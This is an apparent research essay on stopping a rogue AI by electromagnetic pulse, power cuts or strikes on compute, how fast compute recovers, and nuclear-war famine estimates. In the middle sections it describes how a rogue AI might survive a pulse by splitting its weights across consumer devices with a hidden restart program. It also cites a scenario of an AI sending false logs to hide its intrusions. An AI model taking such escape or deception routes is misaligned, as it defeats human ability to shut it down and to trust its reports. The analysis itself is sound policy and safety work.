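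In *voyantvoid's shortform*, the forum user voyantvoid wondered whether attaching long cables to GPUs would make them more vulnerable to a pulse, as a cheap alternative to building shutdown mechanisms into the chips. It might, if the cables ran outside the shielding, but an operator could cut them off, and so could a rogue AI with robots or human helpers. Triggering the pulse would also still require a nuclear explosion, and the pulse would damage the power grid too, which has far longer wires.

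Vermeer's analysis relies only on E1. He treats E3's damage to the grid mostly as harm to people, and leaves for future work the question of whether it could be used to cut off the AI's power. This is a gap, because there is better evidence that a pulse could cause a regional blackout than that it would destroy shielded chips. However, a data centre with its own gas plant could keep running during a blackout after a waterworks had used up its few days of diesel.

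### Enough weapons

Vermeer estimates that a burst below about 100 km, low enough to produce the strongest fields, could expose more than a million square kilometres, but that most of this area would receive less than half the peak field. About 100,000 square kilometres would receive more than 75 percent of the peak. He therefore concludes that covering the contiguous United States at that level would take roughly 50 to 100 bursts.

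He also gives what he calls an extreme notional example, in which the pulses have to cover a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres. If each burst covers 100,000 square kilometres, that would take about 150 bursts. The table adds the same calculation for all land, and compares each number of bursts with the 3,700 warheads in the US military stockpile.

| Area covered at more than 75 percent of peak | Bursts | Share of US stockpile |
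|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | 50–100 | 1–3 percent |
| A tenth of the world's land | about 150 | 4 percent |
| All land | about 1,500 | 41 percent |

These estimates are very rough. Vermeer took the area per burst from his own reading of a single diagram by Savage and colleagues, then got the other numbers by division. This assumes that the strongly exposed patches fit together without gaps or overlaps. Over the United States, each patch is a curved band south of ground zero, not a disc directly under the burst as Vermeer describes it, so complete coverage would probably take more bursts than he estimates.

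The field strength needed to disable the equipment makes a much larger difference, and nobody can say how many weapons the plan needs without knowing it. A single burst at 400 km exposes nearly twice the area of the contiguous United States, though at lower field strengths. If a weak pulse could stop the AI, a few bursts might be enough, but if the pulse had to destroy chips inside metal buildings, even 100 might fail. Vermeer acknowledges this link between his first two assumptions.

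Not every warhead would be available for this use, because the weapons need suitable designs and delivery vehicles. Vermeer assumes rather than shows that the United States has or could acquire enough of them even for a small set of targets, such as all the data centres in one country. The bursts would also have to be staggered, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which needs time to recover before another can produce a full pulse. Vermeer does not know how long this takes. Presumably only neighbouring bursts would interfere with each other, but any delay would give the AI time to react to the first explosions.

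### More harm to the AI than to people

To satisfy the third assumption, a pulse would have to damage the AI badly and also leave people better able to resist it than they were before. Vermeer writes that the AI might recover by controlling shielded robots that the pulse hardly affected, or by restoring itself from backups. In either case, people would have crippled the computers, telephones and power supply they needed to fight it.

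Backups are a serious difficulty, because a pulse destroys equipment and an AI model is a set of files that can be copied. A copy on an unplugged drive in a cupboard would very probably survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how an AI might prepare for a pulse. It could split its weights, the numbers that make up the model, among many consumer devices, along with a program that monitored the news for signs that the emergency was ending and then restarted the AI across those devices, though it might run very slowly. Phones and other small devices are among the electronics most likely to survive a pulse, so weights stored on them could survive too.

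This objection applies to an AI that is already trying to survive, and is weaker against the broader claim that a war would stop AI. Developers who lost their data centres would still have copies of their models, but could not train much larger ones until they had new hardware. A pulse might therefore delay AI research even if it failed to destroy a rogue AI.

The harm to people would come mostly from the loss of services. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 436*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, expects a large-scale pulse attack to cause mass death as health care and food supplies break down. Gruetzemacher divides emergency measures into three classes by severity and puts the widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure in the highest. He thinks such a shutdown would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medicine, food and water. In a footnote, he mentions HEMP and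 nuclear weapons as possible ways to cause one. He peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so their agreement about the harm is not fully independent.

A simple calculation shows what the comparison requires. Let *a* be the probability that the AI kills everyone if nobody uses the pulse, and *b* the probability that it does so after a pulse. Let *d* be the share of humanity that the pulse itself would kill. Then the pulse raises the expected number of survivors only if

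(1 − *b*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *a*

Suppose, for illustration, that the pulse would kill half of humanity. If the AI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, even a pulse that removed the danger completely would leave the expected share of survivors unchanged. The same would be true if the pulse lowered the chance from 90 percent to 80. But if the pulse lowered it from 90 percent to 10, the expected share of survivors would rise from 10 percent to 45, and the case for using the pulse would be strong.

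Someone who cares deeply about future generations would accept a higher death toll, because extinction would also prevent all later lives. But that person would still need a reason to think that *b* is well below *a*, which is hard to establish given the uncertainty about shielding and hidden copies. If the attack damaged people's defences more than it damaged the AI, *b* would be higher than *a*, and the pulse would be a mistake at any value of *d*.

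The government would also have to be right about the AI, because if it were wrong, it would itself have caused a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher says that a shutdown on this scale needs verification with extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level, but concedes that nobody may be able to reach that confidence quickly.

### No nuclear retaliation

A worldwide attack would mean exploding American nuclear weapons above other countries to cripple their infrastructure. Vermeer points out that, without communication and some credible signal of intent, this would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He expects it could provoke nuclear-armed adversaries, and even partner nations, to respond in kind. Clark adds that another country might attack first if it expected the pulse.

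Existing arrangements for preventing such a misunderstanding are limited, especially between Washington and Beijing. Even a warning might not help much. The American president would have to persuade the other leaders, perhaps within minutes, that the approaching missiles would knock out only their electricity and computers. They would have good reason to object even if they believed it. An AI as capable as the one Vermeer imagines might also forge or discredit the messages.

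The nuclear powers could solve the problem of trust by agreeing in advance. But governments that trusted each other enough to allow nuclear explosions over their own territory could probably also agree to shut down their data centres and networks, which would make most of the explosions unnecessary. Vermeer himself argues that planning with partners before a crisis could make local and national responses possible instead of one unilateral act.

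The United States could instead limit the bursts to its own territory. This would lower the risk of retaliation and could reach most of the world's AI compute. It would still expose parts of Canada and Mexico to the pulses, and it would not affect copies of the AI on other continents.

### Vermeer's verdict

Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially if the effect had to be worldwide, and concludes that HEMP "may not be a viable technical option". He leaves it open only as a last resort against an AI with a strong physical presence, such as robots. Clark summarizes the conclusion more bluntly, saying that the downsides make the option unviable.

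The calculation above shows that a desperate government could have a reason to try a pulse if it believed that the AI would otherwise almost certainly kill everyone. But it would be relying on an effect that nobody has measured, and it would risk losing its own power and communications when it needed them most.

### Switching off a known site

If authorities know which data centre is running the AI, Vermeer prefers cutting power to that site or region. This would leave electricity and medical care intact in the rest of the country, and no foreign government could mistake it for a nuclear attack. Staff could also reconnect the power if the alarm was false.

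In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI fast enough. They place cutting the power last in a sequence of six responses, after monitoring, voluntary disconnection from networks, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the building by its operator, and compelled disconnection from networks. If the companies refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court.

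Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm false logs so that nobody notices. The original developer cannot turn it off. They note that officials might disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened.

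Backup generators could keep a data centre running for a time after the grid was disconnected, or after a pulse that blacked out the grid but spared the building. In July 2024 about 70 data centres in Virginia switched to backup supplies when a high-voltage line failed, and about 40 did so in February 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reproduced by alchristie in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. Police at a known site would have simpler options than a pulse. They could block the road to diesel tankers, so that a site on backup power would stop once its tanks ran dry, and if it had a gas plant, someone could close the pipeline valve.

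Companies and legislators are working on faster methods. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI set out to build fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe cases after its AI agents attacked the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act in Congress would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that might cause catastrophic damage. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that in September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, and that any such law could take months to pass.

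These measures are of little use if nobody knows where the AI is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists finding the hardware as a first task in an emergency, and warns that this may be effectively impossible if the AI has spread beyond a few data centres. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, so the AI could be running at any of many small sites that no satellite survey would identify. A pulse covers a wide area, but without a location the government would have to target whole continents, which would require the most weapons, do the most harm to people and carry the greatest risk of retaliation.

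## How attacks on data centres and chip factories would delay AI

A war can destroy computers with missiles, bombs and fire, or disable them with an electromagnetic pulse. Either way, how long AI is delayed depends mainly on how quickly the industry can replace them. AI hardware is unusual in this respect because the industry has grown so fast that most of its equipment is nearly new.

### Stock and flow

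Data centres hold the stock of installed compute, and chip factories produce the flow of new compute added each month or year.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had tripled that year, and some of the chips were not yet running because shipping and installation take time. If the lag is three months, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running, and if it is six months, about 12 million. An attacker who destroyed every working AI data centre that day would therefore have missed 20 to 40 percent of this computing power.

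Growth has slowed since the rush after ChatGPT but is still very fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The figure of 3.3-fold a year for total compute, also from Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, covers the whole period since 2022 and so includes the 2023 surge. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the latest yearly figure, from November 2026, as 2.6-fold.

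In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the accelerators that Google designs. Together, they have as much computing power as 2 million H100s, or a tenth of what the entire industry had sold by the end of 2025.

### How long replacement takes

Suppose that the stock triples every year, that an attack destroys 90 percent of it, and that the factories carry on as planned. Let *S* be the stock on the day of the attack, *g* the yearly growth factor and *d* the share destroyed. Without an attack, the stock after *t* years would be *Sgᵗ*. The attack removes *dS* once and changes nothing else, which leaves

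*S*(*gᵗ* − *d*)

The stock is back at its old level when *gᵗ* = 1 + *d*, so the time this takes, in years, is

*t* = ln(1 + *d*) / ln(*g*)

With *g* = 3 and *d* = 0.9, this is ln 1.9 / ln 3 years, or about seven months. The table also gives the result for slower growth of 2.5-fold a year.

| Share of compute destroyed | Stock triples each year | Stock grows 2.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4.4 months | 5.3 months |
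| 90 percent | 7.0 months | 8.4 months |
| 100 percent | 7.6 months | 9.1 months |

The earlier estimate of a little under two years for a 90 percent loss rested on the more pessimistic assumption that chip production would shrink along with the stock of chips and then grow back. The shorter time is the better guide after an attack on data centres alone, because the attack would not slow chip factories. Nobody would have to rebuild the lost sites, since the new chips would go to sites that were due to open anyway. If the attacker also destroyed the sites under construction, or the power lines to them, chips would pile up in warehouses and recovery would take longer.

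One measure of the delay is how long developers take to regain the compute they had before the attack. People who worry about superintelligence care more about when developers reach some higher level, because a future system may need several times the compute that exists today. If it needs *m* times the stock on the day of the attack, the attack postpones it by ln(1 + *d*/*m*) / ln(*g*) years, where *d* is the share of the stock destroyed and *g* is the factor by which the stock grows each year. If the factories also stop for three years and then resume at their old pace, the delay is three years longer. The table assumes *g* = 3 and *d* = 0.9.

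| Compute needed, compared with the day of the attack | Delay if factories keep working | Delay if factories stop for three years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 7 months | 3 years 7 months |
| 3 times as much | 3 months | 3 years 3 months |
| 9 times as much | 1 month | 3 years 1 month |

The delay from destroying data centres shrinks as new chips come to far outnumber those lost, whereas a halt in chip production delays every later level of computing power by the full length of the halt. An attacker who wants a long delay would therefore do better to hit a few chip factories than many data centres. The calculation somewhat understates the delay because it leaves out the research that people would have done on the lost computers.

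### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Governments might attack one another's data centres to delay AI. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would do this, and that the threat could keep any of them from racing to superintelligence. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power dares attack another because the attacker would be destroyed in return.

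Governments may fear that a country that alone had superintelligence might be able to overpower every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to prevent this by force, through cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computers and power supplies. Large AI projects are hard to protect because they depend on expensive equipment in places that everyone can see. Rivals could begin by secretly sabotaging a training run and keep missiles as a last resort. A government that expected such attacks would have little reason to race to build superintelligence.

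Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the sabotage would stop the rival from succeeding, or at least delay it long enough to matter. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this requirement, because retaliation deters by being terrible, even though it comes too late to prevent the attack.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts the MAIM proposal's picture of the rivalry but questions whether sabotage could prevent a rival's progress. It adds that the proposal has no clear line that a rival must not cross, and no good way to tell whether someone has crossed it. Because the stakes are so high and so much is unknown, either side could easily miscalculate.

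*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that attackers will eventually have less to strike, because improved algorithms and hardware, and training spread over many sites, will let developers surpass today's most advanced AI without large data centres. But a country that lost its large data centres would still be behind a rival whose data centres survived, because the rival would benefit from the same improvements.

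The same paper gives a reason to think that MAIM could cause the nuclear war it is meant to avoid. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. A government that felt bound to carry out that threat would be firing missiles at a nuclear-armed state.

### A model of strikes on AI compute

A simulation published in 2026 estimates how long physical strikes could delay AI. It tracks the compute of the United States and China month by month, with and without an attack, and compares when each country would have enough to train various AI systems, the most demanding of which is a superintelligence.

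The simulation uses an existing forecast for growth in the world's compute, and data on known sites and clusters for each country's share. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, but its share falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack because the author assumes that the United States will partly close off imports, smuggling and remote access. The simulation also includes a model of software progress, in which more compute leads to better algorithms.

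Software matters because the simulation measures effective compute, which is the chips' raw power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers find a way to train the same system with half the calculations, each surviving chip provides twice as much effective compute. An attack destroys chips but leaves earlier algorithmic discoveries intact, and researchers can keep looking for more on the remaining hardware.

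The author then varied the scale of the attack.

| Attack | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50 to 90 percent of a country's compute once | Very little delay |
| Destroy the advanced chip factories only | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much shorter if the attack comes late |
| Do both | Not much more peak delay, but the effect holds up better in a late attack |
| Do both, then destroy 90 percent of new compute every month | Longest delay |

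Overall, the delay is roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, no scenario delays it by more than three years. The first row agrees with the simple calculation above, in which new production soon replaces the chips lost in a one-off attack.

Destroying chip factories would delay AI most while AI is still immature, but that is when a government has the least evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify an act of war. By the time the evidence is strong, the defender has installed most of the chips it needs. The attacker would also have to hit several dozen sites in the territory of a nuclear-armed rival, some of them more than once. China would face the harder task because it has more to destroy and relies on imported Nvidia chips from the same factories it would be attacking.

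The ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the exact figures, which depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems will increasingly speed up AI research, so that software improves quickly even when chips are scarce. If software progress needs large amounts of new hardware, the same attacks would cause longer delays. The simulation also takes the percentage destroyed as an input and does not model whether an attacker could achieve it.

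### What a government could do with the surviving chips

The defender can shorten the delay by seizing the chips that survive and giving them to its leading AI project. In the simulation, the government hands over nine-tenths of the remaining compute, and the project uses all of it for research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of attacking both factories and data centres. After an attack on factories alone, the leading project could end up with more compute than in peacetime. A blockade of Taiwan intended to slow the leading American project might therefore speed it up.

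Pooling works so well because the leading developers use only part of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of the compute in operation. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half between them. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

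By Epoch AI's count, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If 72 percent of the 16 million H100 equivalents in operation were in the United States, the country had about 11.5 million. By this rough calculation, an attacker would have had to destroy about 84 percent of them before nine-tenths of what survived was less than OpenAI alone had been using.

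Pooled chips would be harder to use than this suggests, because they are of several incompatible designs and sit in many different places. Engineers could use them for experiments but could not easily combine them for one huge training run. The share of the world's compute available to pool is also shrinking. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the total and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the total tripled, they would have about four-fifths within five years, leaving a much smaller share for a government to redistribute.

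### Taiwan and the other single suppliers

Replacing lost chips depends on the supply of new ones, which a very small number of companies control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three things that an advanced accelerator needs: a logic wafer, high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging. TSMC makes the wafers, the silicon discs that carry the processors' circuits, with its most advanced processes. The memory comes mostly from South Korea. TSMC also does the packaging, which mounts processor and memory together.

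The scarcest of these components limits output. If a war in Korea stopped most memory production, TSMC could not make up for it by producing more processors. A new fab in another country would do little for AI if nobody outside Taiwan could package its chips.

All these companies have critical suppliers of their own. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and American firms supply much of the other equipment and most of the design software. A nuclear war confined to Europe and North America could therefore damage chip production even if every fab in Asia survived. Those fabs could presumably keep running on their existing machines until they needed parts or expert repairs that nobody could provide.

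Chip production is also concentrated within Taiwan. TSMC has six major fabs around the Hsinchu Science Park, which also houses more than 600 technology companies and research bodies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection*, a researcher at the bureau that runs the park suggested that a single missile there would cut world economic output by 6 to 10 percent and halt iPhone production for several years. This estimate seems too high for one conventional missile, which would have to stop six fabs at once, and TSMC has factories elsewhere in Taiwan. It is much more plausible for a nuclear warhead.

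Huawei's output is far too small to fill the gap. The company has built an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia with its own Ascend chips, but Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, makes this point against forecasts in which China moves against the island only because of an AI race. When it appeared, users of the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The post's author, who is not a specialist on China, thought the first figure might be a little high.

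The author is also unsure which side would gain. The United States and China both rely heavily on Taiwan for chips, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China during a war. The United States would still have TSMC's fab in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. China's own fabs would probably keep running unless someone bombed them. Capturing TSMC's buildings would not help China much, since much of the company's advantage lies in its engineers' knowledge, and few of them would want to work for an occupier. China might gain more by threatening Taiwan and settling for better access to its chips.

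### Why estimates run from 20 months to 15 years

Published estimates of how long it would take to recover from the loss of Taiwan differ by a factor of nine. The same post cites both a report estimating that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC and a discussion suggesting that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

The two figures are estimates of different things. Samsung and Intel already run advanced fabs, so 20 months may be a fair guess at how long they would need to match TSMC's technology. Matching its output would take longer, because a chipmaker needs several years to build and equip a new fab and then has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. TSMC is exceptionally good at raising yields, and much of what it knows has never left the company.

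The 15-year figure assumes that the whole Taiwanese industry disappears, including the firms that supply materials and parts to chip factories in other countries. Samsung and Intel could then have trouble keeping their existing factories running, let alone building new ones. Chipmakers would also all be ordering the same machines at once from suppliers that could not expand quickly. The engineers who might have trained new staff could be dead or trapped in Taiwan.

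The longer estimate is weaker as a forecast for AI in particular, because it covers all microprocessors, and governments and companies would surely prioritise AI chips over chips for toys and televisions. It also dates from a discussion several years ago, before TSMC began production in Arizona. The shorter estimate, however, looks optimistic if the war also disrupts shipping, kills engineers or spreads to South Korea.

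Adding each figure to the worked example gives a rough range for the delay. If 90 percent of the stock were also lost and production stayed at zero until it fully recovered, compute would take between a little over two years and more than fifteen years to regain its old level. Production would probably return in stages, with the first replacement chips costing more and performing worse than the originals.

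### The Iran war of 2026

The war with Iran is the best recent test of how a distant conflict affects AI infrastructure. It began at the end of February 2026 and soon stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Iran attacked Oracle and Amazon data centres, but these were ordinary cloud sites, so the strikes destroyed little or no AI compute. The greater danger for AI was that the war would cut off supplies to chip factories and power stations.

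Gas was the most obvious worry, because Taiwan and South Korea get 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from it and import it by ship. The closure removed about a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, and prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70 percent. American prices hardly moved, because the United States produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already full.

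Even so, Epoch AI thought the chip factories were unlikely to stop. TSMC used about 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but its power bill of roughly $3 billion was only about 3 percent of its revenue. Its operating profit was more than half of its revenue, so a tenfold rise in the price of electricity would have used up only about half of that profit. Existing data centres could also absorb a large rise, since the electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year and renting one out brings in more than $15,000. Planned sites in Europe and Asia were at greater risk, because a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could be enough to cancel some of them.

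Helium was in shorter supply. Fabs use it to cool wafers and as an inert gas, and about a third of the world's supply came from the Gulf, mostly Qatar. South Korea said it had enough to last through June. Experts expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers, though getting the gas to them could be difficult.

The war also threatened investment in AI. Gulf states had reportedly committed about $300 billion, and a long closure would have cut the oil income that funded it. But Epoch AI estimated this investment at tens of billions of dollars a year, which is small compared with worldwide spending on AI equipment.

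Epoch AI forecast that the war would probably not derail the growth of compute. The writer wrote this the day after a ceasefire that was still in doubt, and stressed that he was no expert on war or energy. Later figures are consistent with the forecast. The total computing power of the Google accelerators that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the wider industry also kept growing.

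The closure of Hormuz is most relevant to wars far from the main centres of AI, such as a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. It suggests that AI could survive severe shortages of gas and helium, because chipmakers are rich enough to outbid nearly everyone else. But they could do so only if markets stayed open and there was still gas and helium to buy. A government without enough gas for both hospitals and chip factories might seize it to heat the hospitals. A regional nuclear war could also cause a nuclear winter, and the closure of Hormuz provides no evidence about the effects of that.

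### What a large nuclear war would change

The estimate of one to five years assumes that the attacked country still has a working government, money to rebuild and people who keep building. The simulation's stated condition is that the state is determined to race on and pays whatever it costs. A limited conventional attack might leave all of that in place, but a large nuclear exchange would probably destroy much of it.

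Attacks could make AI harder to finance even if no nuclear weapons were used. Few investors would put a billion dollars into a building that an enemy had just shown it would bomb, and few companies would insure it, so the government would have to provide money or insurance. In 2026 worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres approached $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, according to Epoch AI. This spending used up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. These companies earn their money from advertising, online shopping and business software, and would lose much of it if their customers' cities were in ruins.

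Recovery would take much longer if spending fell. When the stock of compute is tripling every year, factories are producing new compute at a rate of about 1.1 times the existing stock per year. If production stayed at that rate, they would replace a 90 percent loss in about ten months. At a quarter of that rate, they would need a little over three years. At a tenth, they would need about eight years, and many of the first replacements might wear out before the last ones arrived.

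Pooling the surviving chips would also become harder. Officials would have to find them, take control of them and supply them with power while also caring for millions of injured and hungry people. A government still fighting might do it anyway if it believed AI would help it win. New data centres would compete with homes and waterworks for electricians, generators and scarce large transformers.

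How much of the stock and the flow survived would depend on where the war took place.

| War | Existing compute | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude bursts over the United States only | Much of it idle, some damaged | Asian fabs intact, but their largest customers in crisis |
| United States and Russia | Most American compute lost | Asian fabs may stand, but could lose American and European suppliers |
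| War in Korea | Mostly intact | Severe shortage of memory |
| War confined to Taiwan and the sea around it | Mostly intact | Almost no advanced processors or packaging |
| United States and China, including Taiwan | Most of the world's compute lost | Production stops, perhaps for many years |

In the second case, AI development might move to another country instead of stopping. If the United States lost all its compute but the Asian fabs kept working, the world would regain its old total in about seven months, according to the formula above and assuming the latest rate of growth. Other countries would have to buy the chips, and none now spends nearly as much on them as the United States. Japan, the Gulf states or European countries outside the war could buy part of the output, probably at much lower prices.

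The last case is the most likely to cause a delay of a decade or more, because the war would destroy the computers, the factories and the two governments most able to pay for replacements. The length of the delay would depend on how well the surviving societies held together.

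## How long computing would take to recover after a large nuclear war

A society has to feed its people before it can spare workers to rebuild chip factories, and a nuclear war might cause famine even in countries that no warhead hits. Estimates for the same war range from almost no famine deaths to hundreds of millions, and for the largest war they exceed 5 billion. How long computing takes to recover depends partly on which estimates are right and on what the survivors could still do.

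### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion can set fire to materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires in the wreckage. If enough fires merge, they form a firestorm, in which hot air rises in a single column and draws in wind from all sides. A firestorm hardly spreads, but it burns nearly everything inside it and sends smoke higher than an ordinary moving fire.

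The effect on the climate depends largely on how high the smoke rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes soot out in about a week. There is no rain in the stratosphere, which begins at about 7 km near the poles and 18 km near the equator, so soot that reaches it can stay for years and spread around the world. Soot can keep rising after the fire is out because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. According to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 rose from 14 km to 30 km between January and March 2020.

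With enough soot in the stratosphere, less sunlight reaches the ground. The land cools quickly, rainfall declines, and crops ripen late or die of cold.

### Estimates of the famine

The best-known estimates come from Alan Robock and Lili Xia's group at Rutgers University. Robock and Xia (2025) write in *India and Pakistan Remind Us We Need to Stop the Risk* that a war between India and Pakistan could starve one to two billion people within two years, and a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than six billion. They base this on the group's 2022 study, which ran a climate model with six amounts of soot and used the results to simulate crops and fisheries. The last two columns of the table give the change in food available in the second year, compared with 2010.

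| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years | Food in the US | Food in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | +71% | −2% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | −0.5% | −41% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | −33% | −60% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | −60% | −75% |
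| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | −79% | −82% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | −99% | more than −99% |

Every row except the last describes a war between India and Pakistan. The United States gains food in the first row because the study assumes that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. In the worst case, cropland cools by almost 15°C on average, and the cold lasts more than ten years.

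The study also assumes that stored food runs out in the first year, that countries stop trading food, and that each country feeds as many people as it can on 1,911 kilocalories a day and gives the rest nothing. The higher figure of six billion assumes instead that farmers carry on as before and keep feeding grain to animals.

Some of these assumptions probably overstate the famine. The study leaves out cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses and foods such as seaweed that need little light, and it does not subtract the dead from the number of people to feed. Trade matters even more. If the world shared its food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops now fed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. But the study also ignores shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would reduce harvests further.

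The numbers of weapons are also high. India and Pakistan together have well under 500 warheads. The 4,400 weapons in the last row, which also fall on cities in China, Japan and western Europe, outnumber all the warheads now deployed worldwide. The National Academies suggest 2,000 warheads as a baseline for a large exchange, and think countries are more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. A smaller war could still produce as much soot if the cities burned more completely.

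### The dispute over how high the soot would rise

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory reached a very different result for the smallest of these wars. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the climate afterwards. Their simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million assumed in earlier studies, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 km, where weather removes it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter, and the significant effects on temperature ended within five years.

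They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly at 9 to 13 km, and got about as much cooling as the earlier studies. So the two sides largely agree on what soot would do at that height. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an explosion over a crowded city.

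Critics object that the Los Alamos fire simulation left out moisture. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses in a rising plume, which can lift the smoke several more kilometres, according to the National Academies. Other simulations suggest that a relative humidity of about 50 percent is enough for a firestorm to carry soot into the stratosphere, and most of the world is that humid for most of the year. This objection is serious but applies only if firestorms form. The Nagasaki fire covered about a quarter of the area of the Hiroshima fire, perhaps because there was less to burn and hills blocked some of the heat.

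Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, modelled the same war and got results between the two. Low-intensity fires, whose smoke rose only 2 to 4 km, had a negligible effect on the climate, but the effect grew as the fires became more intense. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much fuel a modern city contains and how much of it burns. The fires of the 1940s may be a poor guide to this because building materials have changed.

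*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, an essay by a contractor for a charity that studies food supply after disasters, adjusts the two sides' results to a common basis and finds that their estimates of soot per kiloton differ by a factor of about 68.

Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly do not. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger. But Robock and Xia, on the other side, campaign for disarmament, so possible bias is not a reason to dismiss either side's models.

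The National Academies' committee ran no models of its own and did not choose between the two sides. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how people and economies would respond. A United Nations panel expects to report in 2027.

The Los Alamos result is a good reason to doubt that a hundred small weapons would cause worldwide famine. It is a much weaker guide to a large exchange, in which more powerful weapons would burn many more cities and some would probably suffer firestorms. Even a regional war could have effects far outside the region. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reports average cooling of about 1°C across the Northern Hemisphere in the first year, and a drop of up to around 4°C in the United States.

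### What chip-making requires of a society

The main chip-making economies would be unusually vulnerable to a collapse in the food trade. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each import more than half of their calories. If grain exporters kept their harvests at home, a fab in Taiwan could escape the war undamaged and still lose its staff to hunger or farm work. Governments would probably feed essential engineers first, but a fab also depends on lorry drivers, electricians and port workers, and on enough public order for them to get to work.

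A fab needs uninterrupted electric power as well. A wafer takes around three months to go through hundreds of steps, and a short power cut can ruin many of the wafers in progress. Unlike a flour mill, an advanced fab could not operate if power were available for only eight hours a day.

The silicon used in chips can contain no more than about one foreign atom in a billion, and the water and gases used to make them must be similarly pure. Japanese firms make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. It goes bad within about a year, so a stockpile would not last long.

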